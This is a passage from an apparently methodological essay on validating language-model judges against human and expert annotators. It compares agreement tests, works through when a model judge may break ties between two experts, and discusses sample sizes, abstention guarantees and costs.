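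Together, the two studies include only four different expert-graded datasets, none from a profession such as medicine or law. Their results give good reason to expect a judge to have more trouble replacing experts than crowd workers, but they are too narrow to estimate how often a current model could replace a physician.

### Two tests on the same labels

Nine of the 20 datasets also met the alt-test's requirements, so Omar and colleagues ran both tests on these datasets, using the same items and the same judges' labels. They used each judge's best prompt and set the alt-test's margin to 0.1 throughout.

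| Dataset | Human alpha | Judges | Passed AltRA-Test | Passed alt-test | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMOS (speech quality) | 0.05 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| DICES-350 (safety of chatbot replies) | 0.20 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| EPIC (irony) | 0.20 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 10k-Prompts | 0.37 | 11 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| SummEval | 0.60 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| ConvAbuse | 0.71 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| CEBaB (star ratings) | 0.72 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
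| Flickr8k-Expert | 0.87 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Loneliness | 0.90 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | | 94 | 44 | 42 | 68 |

The totals are almost the same, but whether a judge passed often depended on which test was used. The tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases (72%), a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Of those 68 cases, 22 come from CEBaB, where every judge passed both tests, and Loneliness, where every judge failed both. On the other seven datasets, the tests agreed in 46 of 72 cases.

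The largest difference was on EPIC, where nine judges passed the AltRA-Test and none passed the alt-test. Different annotators had labelled different items in EPIC, and the alt-test needs enough data on each annotator. Annotators qualified for the comparison if they had labelled at least 30 of the evaluated items, which is very few for showing non-inferiority at a margin of 0.1. The AltRA-Test avoids this problem by pooling the labels.

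The result was the opposite on DICES-350, where 123 people had labelled every item. Gemini 3.7 Flash won against 81% of them and passed the alt-test comfortably, but it failed the AltRA-Test because it cut the panel's alpha from 0.20 to at most 0.10. With so many labels per item, lack of data cannot explain this result. Unlike alpha, the alt-test does not account for chance agreement or the size of the judge's errors.

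DICES-350 was also the only dataset with enough annotators for the Statistical Turing Test. Only two of the 11 judges passed it, and three passed its one-sided version. So the same labels would justify using nine, four, three or two judges, depending on the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests, but neither passed the AltRA-Test within every demographic group of annotators.

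Different models did better on the two tests on SummEval. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, won against all three experts in the alt-test, although it lowered their alpha from 0.60 to 0.51. GPT-5.6 Terra lowered alpha by less but won against only one expert. The alt-test margin was 0.1, half the 0.2 that the test's designers recommend for experts. At 0.2, all six judges that passed would still pass, and others might too.

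Omar and colleagues point out that without gold labels nobody can tell which test was right in these cases. Each test also depends on its own margin, so different margins would have produced a different pattern of agreement.

### A check against gold labels

One of the 20 datasets, CIFAR-10H, has gold labels. It consists of small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, and the original CIFAR-10 collection supplies the correct category for each. On the 300 photographs in the study, the average annotator was right 94% of the time. Omar and colleagues compared the AltRA-Test's verdicts with the accuracy of 45 settings, each pairing one of ten models with a prompting method.

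| | At least as accurate as the average annotator | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 8 | 0 |
| Failed | 1 | 36 |

The verdict matched the accuracy in 44 of 45 settings, but most of these were easy cases. The human alpha was 0.88, and the default margin allowed it to fall to about 0.87. In 33 settings the judge lowered it to 0.84 or less, so almost any sensible test would have rejected those judges. The other 12 settings, which included all eight passes, used one of the three closely related Gemini models and left alpha between 0.88 and 0.90.

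The task also suits a test based on agreement. Nearly every photograph has one right answer that an ordinary person can see, and people who are right 94% of the time don't share many mistakes, so agreeing with them is almost the same as being accurate. But physicians who grade medical answers may share an outdated belief, and a judge that answered correctly would then agree with them less. The CIFAR-10H check cannot show how the test would treat such a judge.

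### Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

A pass or fail result doesn't explain why a judge and a human grader gave different labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that the cause is often an ambiguous text or an unclear coding rule, and that researchers should not automatically count the disagreement as the model's error.

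They took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 random texts from each study's collection. Thirteen models, 165 crowd workers and the three authors, who are doctoral students trained in political science, labelled the texts. All of them made yes-or-no decisions using the same codebook, a written set of definitions and rules. The authors worked separately and did not discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information that the models lacked.

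All but one older, weaker model agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the authors much less often. On tasks where the authors agreed less with each other, the models also agreed less with them. When the authors disagreed about a text, the models also tended to disagree with one another, as did the crowd workers. After Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, agreement rose both among people and between people and the more capable models.

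Some of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If three people split 2–1 on a yes-or-no question, any judge must disagree with at least one of them, so its average disagreement with them on such texts is at least a third. On texts where all three agree, the average can be zero. Any judge that contradicts a unanimous panel less than a third of the time will therefore disagree with people more on the texts that divide them. Disagreement among the models is better evidence, because two models can agree on a text that divides people.

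Despite that evidence, the divided texts may have a correct answer. People and models may split on a text because it is ambiguous or because only a specialist would get it right. The experiment with the clarified codebook supports ambiguity as the explanation for that task. It would be risky to assume the same when two physicians disagree, because one may have overlooked a drug interaction.

The human side of the comparison also has limits. The authors were not the original studies' coders, and they acknowledge not being experts on all 14 subjects. They also wrote the codebooks, with drafting help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. They checked the drafts against the published articles. They also repeated the analysis for three studies that had their own, more detailed codebooks, and the main findings were the same. This makes it less likely that the wording of the codebooks favoured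 the models.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend having several models label the texts and sending the ones they disagree on to people for review. This could save a lot of expert time if the models do disagree on the hard cases. It would miss any text on which all the models make the same mistake, so an evaluator should also have experts check a random sample of the texts the models agree on.

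## When may the judge break a tie between two experts?

Suppose that physicians A and B grade every answer and the judge decides only those on which they split. Assume for now that there are two labels, that each physician is right on a share $p$ of the answers, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on $p^2$ of the answers, and those labels stand. They split on $2p(1-p)$ of the answers, where the final label is right only if the judge is. If $r$ is the judge's accuracy on disputed items, the accuracy of the final labels is

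$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,r$$

With $p$ = 0.85, the physicians split on about a quarter of the answers. Breaking those ties with a coin gives an accuracy of 0.85, the same as letting one physician grade alone. This is true for any $p$, so adding a second expert doesn't improve the labels unless the tie-breaker is better than a coin. A judge with $r$ = 0.6 raises the accuracy to about 0.88. An independent third expert, who is right on 85% of the disputed answers, raises it to about 0.94. Even a perfect tie-breaker would reach only 0.98, because both physicians make the same mistake on 2% of the answers, leaving no tie to break.

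With two labels, this rule gives the same final labels as a majority vote of A, B and the judge. The evaluator can therefore save most of B's work by having A and the judge grade everything and B grade only the answers on which they differ. In the running example, A and the judge agree on 85 of the 100 answers, so B would grade 15 answers instead of 100 and every final label would stay the same. An essay-scoring programme can use software in this way, calling a second human reader only when the software's score differs from the first reader's. However, the evaluator no longer sees how often A and B disagree, so B should still grade a random sample of the answers on which A and the judge agree.

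### What overall agreement leaves out

We can't infer $r$ from a high agreement figure, as two hypothetical judges illustrate. Both work with physicians who are right on 85% of answers.

An independent judge is right on 85% of the answers, whether or not the physicians disagree about them. It agrees with each physician on 74.5% of answers, as often as the physicians agree with each other. When it breaks ties, the final accuracy rises to 94%.

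A copying judge gives the physicians' shared label whenever they agree and picks at random when they split. It is also right on 85% of the answers, and it agrees with each physician on 87% of them, far more often than they agree with each other. But because its tie-breaking votes are random, the final accuracy stays at 85%. A real model trained on the same textbooks the physicians studied, and which repeats their mistakes, could behave much like this judge.

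The evaluator cannot determine $r$ from the judge's agreement with A and B, because every judge averages 50% agreement on the disputed answers. Adding a third expert doesn't solve this if the evaluator then runs the alt-test of Calderon and colleagues, because a disputed item with two labels can never count against the judge in that test.

Published validations often leave the same gap. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B as a judge to code how chatbots respond when a user disagrees with them. On a four-category code for what happened to the chatbot's claim, the judge's kappa with an expert annotator was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human coders. Yet when the two coders agreed on a label, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. This figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four categories into keeping or dropping the claim, and it was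 between 84% and 96% on the other codes. These percentages exclude the responses on which the coders disagreed, which are the only ones a tie-breaker would decide.

### Disputed items are harder than the rest

The formula also overestimates how well the third expert breaks ties, because it treats all items as equally hard. Experts disagree more often on hard items, so a tie-breaker sees a higher proportion of them than the full set contains.

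Suppose that 80% of items are easy and experts are right on 98% of those, while the other 20% are hard and experts are right on only 60%. Each expert is then right on about 90% of all items. Two experts disagree on about 4% of the easy items and 48% of the hard ones, or about 13% of all items. Three quarters of these disputed items are hard, so a third expert from the same pool would be right on only 69% of the disputed items.

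The table compares four tie-breakers in this example. A "further expert" is one who has not yet graded the item.

| Tie-breaker | Right on disputed items | Agrees with a further expert on disputed items | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 50% | 90.4% |
| Judge that is right on 60%, easy or hard | 60% | 54% | 91.7% |
| Third expert | 69% | 63% | 92.9% |
| Judge that never errs | 100% | 69% | 96.8% |

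If all items were equally hard, a third expert would raise accuracy from 90.4% to 97.4%, a gain of 7 points. With hard and easy items mixed, the gain is only 2.5 points.

The right benchmark for the judge is the 63% rate at which two further experts agree with each other on disputed items. If the two labels are equally common among those items, this is a kappa of about 0.26. An evaluator who required a kappa of 0.6 or 0.7 on disputed items would reject every qualified expert and even a judge that never errs, whose kappa with an expert would be only 0.39.

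Nakamura and colleagues measured something close to this in their 14 political science tasks. They held out one of the three coders and separated the texts on which the other two agreed from those on which they split. In the seven tasks where the coders agreed more, the 13 models matched the held-out coder on about 89% of the agreed texts but only 66% of the split ones. In the other seven, the figures were 81% and 65%. When labels are yes-or-no and two coders split, the third is always in the majority. The models therefore sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the splits, clearly more often than chance. Whether this is as good as a human tie-breaker is unknown, because measuring how often people side with the same majority would require a fourth coder.

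The choice of model would matter too. Two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time on texts that all three coders labelled the same way, and about a quarter of the time on texts where the coders disagreed. An evaluator who swapped one model for another could therefore expect to reverse roughly one tie-break in four.

### A test on the disputed items

Experts A and B cannot supply the benchmark for the items they disagree on, so the evaluator needs two more experts, C and D, from the same pool.

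1. A and B grade a random sample, and the evaluator sets aside the items on which they split.
2. C and D grade the disputed items separately. They see no earlier labels, and the evaluator mixes in some undisputed items so that they can't tell which ones caused trouble.
3. The judge grades the same items with the prompt that the evaluator intends to use.
4. The evaluator computes how often C and D agree with each other and how often, on average, the judge agrees with each of them. The difference is the judge's shortfall.
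5. The judge passes if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies below a margin that the evaluator fixed beforehand.

Sometimes it is more practical to show C and D the two competing labels and ask which is right, in which case the evaluator should hide who gave each label and shuffle their order. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, took both precautions in the reverse case, where a person arbitrated between two models. The arbitrator chose GPT-5 mini's label in about 49% of disputes and Claude Sonnet 4.6's in about 41%, and supplied a different label in the remaining one in ten or so, where neither was right. So when a task has more than two possible labels, a tie-breaker who must choose between the two given labels cannot be right every time.

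Both agreement figures have to come from the same items. *Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a set of texts labelled for the car features they mention, reports a kappa of 0.68 between a model and human annotators, and 0.64 between pairs of humans. But the human figure came from the 108 tasks that two people had each done, while the model had redone all 1,301. The paper therefore claims only that the model is as reliable as an additional annotator. Mixing samples would distort a test on disputed items much more. In the example above, experts agree with each other on 87% of all items but on only 63% of disputed ones, so an evaluator who compared the judge's agreement on disputed items with the experts' overall figure would reject even another expert.

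#### How many items it takes

Experts in the example disagree on about 13% of items, so A and B have to grade about 785 items to produce 100 disputes. With 100 disputes, the benchmark of 63% has a 95% interval of about nine points either way.

That is too imprecise for a non-inferiority test. A judge exactly as good as the experts would have an 80% chance of passing only if the margin were at least 13 points. A coin flip is also 13 points worse than the experts, so a margin wide enough for the good judge would let the coin pass too, given enough items. If the evaluator halves the margin, so that the judge must have at least half of the experts' lead over a coin, the test needs about 420 disputed items. A and B would have to grade about 3,300 items to find that many.

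One hundred disputes are enough to test the more modest claim that the judge beats a coin. C and D will agree on about 63 of them, and only these help distinguish the judge from a coin, since the judge again matches exactly one of the two on the rest. A judge as good as the experts would give C and D's shared label on about 70% of the 63 items, while a coin would do so on half. A simple test would have about a 95% chance of detecting this difference. Passing it shows that the judge adds something, though perhaps much less than a third expert would.

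A judge can agree with C and D almost as often as an expert does and still be much less accurate. C and D are often wrong on disputed items themselves, so if the judge makes ten more errors per 100 than an expert, spread evenly over these items, its agreement with them falls by only about four points. The earlier break-even limit was five extra errors per 100, for a wrong grade that costs as much as 20 expert labels. Here that limit corresponds to a margin of about two points in agreement, which would take about 4,600 disputed items to test.

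The comparison can also be unfair to the judge. A judge that is right on 69% of the disputed items, like the third expert, but is no better on the easy ones than on the hard ones, would agree with C and D only 57.5% of the time. It would seem five points worse than an expert despite being just as accurate on those items, because it doesn't find the same ones difficult. Where a slower procedure, such as a review of the medical literature by several specialists, can establish the right answer, it is better to run it on the disputed items and measure $r$ directly. With gold labels for 100 disputes, the estimate of $r$ would still have an interval of nine or ten points either way.

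In the running example, physicians A and B disagreed on 12 of the 100 answers. The judge agreed with physician C on eight of those (67%), but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 86%, and there is no fourth physician to provide a benchmark.

#### Does the judge favour one expert?

When two experts differ in skill, a tie-breaking judge has to be right on disputed items more often than the better expert, not just more often than a coin flip. If A is right on 90% of items and B on 80%, with independent errors, a judge that always sides with A is right on 69% of disputes. But this makes B's work pointless, because the final labels are A's and have the same 90% accuracy.

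The evaluator can count how often the judge sides with each expert on the disputed items and compare that split with those of C and D. A lopsided split does not prove favouritism, because C and D may side with the same expert for good reasons. In the running example, the judge sided with A on seven of the 12 disputed answers and with B on five, while physician C sided with A on nine.

A second count should show how often the judge chooses each label. A lenient judge that marks nearly every disputed answer "correct" will side with whichever physician was more lenient on that answer. It may not favour either physician overall, but it will push the final labels towards "correct".

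### Models that have helped to settle disputes

Some studies have already given models a part in adjudication, though not the job described here.

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) re-examined datasets for detecting hallucinations, which are statements that a source text doesn't support. The researchers collected up to 100 items on which the dataset's label, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. Two people judged each item separately and discussed it if they disagreed. If they still disagreed, a majority vote among the original label, the two models and the two people decided the final label.

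When there are two possible labels, two people who still disagree cancel each other out in such a vote. If the models agree with each other, they break the tie, and if they don't, the original label does. But the adjudicators worked as ordinary readers without special preparation, so these were not splits between experts. They had also read both models' explanations before deciding and may have been persuaded by them, so their agreement with the models is weak evidence that the models were right.

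In *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), a model combined the work of other models that had marked opinions in text. On the simpler of two tasks, 94% of its outputs copied an annotator's answer. On the more detailed task, only 53% did, while 14% recombined parts of different answers and 33% contained something no annotator had proposed. The adjudicating model rereads the source text, so it may notice what all the annotators missed, but it may also introduce new errors. An evaluator who wants only a tie-breaker should restrict the judge to the experts' two labels and record separately when it would have given a different one.

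Neither study measures how often a model is right when two experts disagree, so neither provides an estimate of $r$ for the formula.

### Should anyone break the tie?

Some disputed items have more than one right label, unlike those discussed so far, which each had one that a good enough grader could find. For example, an answer may advise a patient to "see a doctor soon", and whether that is safe depends on what "soon" means to the reader. Two physicians may each think that both "safe" and "unsafe" are defensible, but pick different labels when they have to mark only one on the form.

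*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of rating items that can reasonably take more than one label. Forced choice requires the grader to pick one label, while a response set includes every label the grader considers reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets.

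The reason two experts disagree matters for breaking the tie, because people and models may resolve the same ambiguity in opposite directions. For example, when both labels are defensible, a cautious physician may pick "unsafe" and a model "safe". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, proves that even if graders never make careless errors, forced choices do not contain enough information to recover the response sets (the labels each grader considers reasonable) unless the form has an option for every combination of labels. A yes-or-no form therefore needs a third option, such as "maybe", for items where both answers are reasonable. In that version's simulations, one rating per item on a form with the third option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item on a form without it.

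If experts A and B often choose different labels, an evaluator could ask them to mark every label they would accept. If both accept both labels, they don't disagree, and a tie-breaker would only add an arbitrary choice. If A accepts only "safe" and B accepts only "unsafe", they do disagree, and the dispute is worth settling.

On contested subjects, disagreement between experts may itself be a finding, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues about tasks such as detecting hate speech. Language-model judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, so relying on them can hide differences of opinion that a study should report.

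Clearer instructions can prevent many of the disagreements that would otherwise need a tie-breaker. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified their vague codebook, alpha among the three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, though two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. Before testing a tie-breaker, an evaluator should read the first few dozen disputes for a common cause, which takes less work.

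If disputes remain, the evaluator can leave them unresolved and report a range, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend for ambiguous texts. Suppose A and B agree that 75 of a chatbot's answers are correct and 13 are incorrect, and split on the other 12. Counting the 12 as incorrect and then as correct gives a range of 75% to 87%. If a rival chatbot's range is 55% to 70%, the first chatbot is better however the disputes are settled. If the ranges overlap, the tie-breaker could decide which chatbot wins, and a lenient judge might give a different winner from a strict one.

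The range depends on which items are listed as ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues point out that calling a clear item ambiguous only widens the range, whereas missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. Two experts can agree by chance on an ambiguous item, so their disputes are not a complete list of the ambiguous items.

### A judge that may abstain

The judge could decide only the disputes where it is confident and pass the rest to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) showed in *Trust or Escalate* how to attach a statistical guarantee to such a judge.

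The judge compares two texts and gives a preference and a confidence score. It answers only if the score is above a threshold, which the evaluator sets using a calibration set of items that people have already labelled. The evaluator starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, each time computing an upper confidence bound on how often the judge disagrees with the human label on the items it would answer. The evaluator stops before the bound exceeds a chosen limit. With high probability, the judge's disagreement rate will then stay within that limit on the new items it answers, if they are of the same kind.

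The model computes its confidence score by imitating several annotators. It answers the same question up to five times, each time after seeing a few examples labelled by a different person, and the score is the average probability it gives to its preferred answer. For GPT-4 Turbo, this cut the gap between confidence and actual agreement by about half or more compared with using the model's own probability. On a set of chatbot comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of items when it answered all of them. A chain of three models, which passed uncertain items from cheaper models to GPT-4, met a target of 85% agreement in 91% of runs while answering 63% of the items.

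The guarantee does not transfer to disputed items, because it covers average agreement over everything the judge answers, and most of those items are easy. If 5% of them are disputed, a judge could agree with people on only half of the disputed items and 93% of the rest, and still exceed a target of 90%. Jung and colleagues found that the guarantee still held when the calibration and test sets contained the outputs of different chatbots, but going from all items to disputed ones is a much larger change.

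An evaluator could restore the guarantee by calibrating only on disputed items, using labels from additional experts. Jung and colleagues used 500 calibration items in their main experiments. In the earlier example, A and B would have to grade about 3,900 items to produce 500 disputes.

The judge may also abstain on most of the items it was meant to settle. Jung and colleagues gathered several human labels per item and found that, on average, 82% of the labels matched the majority on items where the judge abstained, compared with 90% on items it answered. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that answered questions about court opinions and could choose "hard to say". The models were less certain on questions where the three human annotators agreed less. Abstaining on such items is sensible, but it limits how much work the judge can save as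 a tie-breaker.

The judge could still be useful for catching slips. In the example, a quarter of the disputes concern easy items that one expert got wrong. If the judge could recognise these and grade them as well as an expert does, a third expert would have to settle only the other three quarters. The final accuracy would be 92.9%, the same as if a third expert settled every dispute.

Asking the judge how sure it is will not identify the slips. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 500 imaginary three-sided dice with known biases. The model read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when it had no information about the die, but only 15 when it had a strong description and its predictions were almost perfect. The model also predicted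 how people would divide on 3,113 real sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. Its predictions were far off, yet its confidence averaged above 90.

Lail, who works at the company Composo AI, distinguishes uncertainty that arises because experts really disagree from uncertainty that arises because the judge has too little information about their views. More expert labels reduce only the second kind. On the sentence pairs, sending experts the items with the most uncertainty of the second kind removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. But sending the items with the fewest labels worked about as well. That rule can't rank ties, because every item on which A and B split has exactly two labels. Lail's method relied mostly on label counts in this experiment, so we don't yet know whether it can distinguish one disputed item from another.

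For factual disputes, a judge could look for evidence before referring the item to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an unsure judge searches the web and grades the item again, and it flags the item for a person only if it is still unsure. This suits a dispute that arose because one physician missed a published drug interaction, but it is unlikely to help when an answer's wording is ambiguous.

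### Third expert, discussion or judge

Letting A and B discuss their disputes is the cheapest way to resolve them with human experts. It should catch most slips, since an expert will usually recognize their own slip when a colleague points it out. In the example, a discussion that corrected every slip but settled the hard items no better than a coin flip would raise the final accuracy to 92.0%, achieving almost two thirds of the gain from a third expert. On hard items, though, the more senior or more stubborn physician may prevail whether or not they are right. The evaluator should also save the original labels, because labels agreed on in discussion can't be used to measure how well A and B agree independently.

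A third expert costs one label per dispute and gets more of the disputes right than a weak judge. The extra cost is worth paying when a wrong label does damage worth more than

$$\frac{1}{r_E - r_J}$$

expert labels, where $r_E$ and $r_J$ are the accuracies of the third expert and the judge on disputed items. In the example, with 0.69 for the expert and 0.60 for the judge, the break-even point is about 11 labels.

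Testing the judge on 420 disputed items takes 840 labels from C and D. With the same number of labels, a third expert could settle all the disputes in about 6,600 new items. An evaluator with only a few thousand items to grade should therefore skip the test and hire the third expert.
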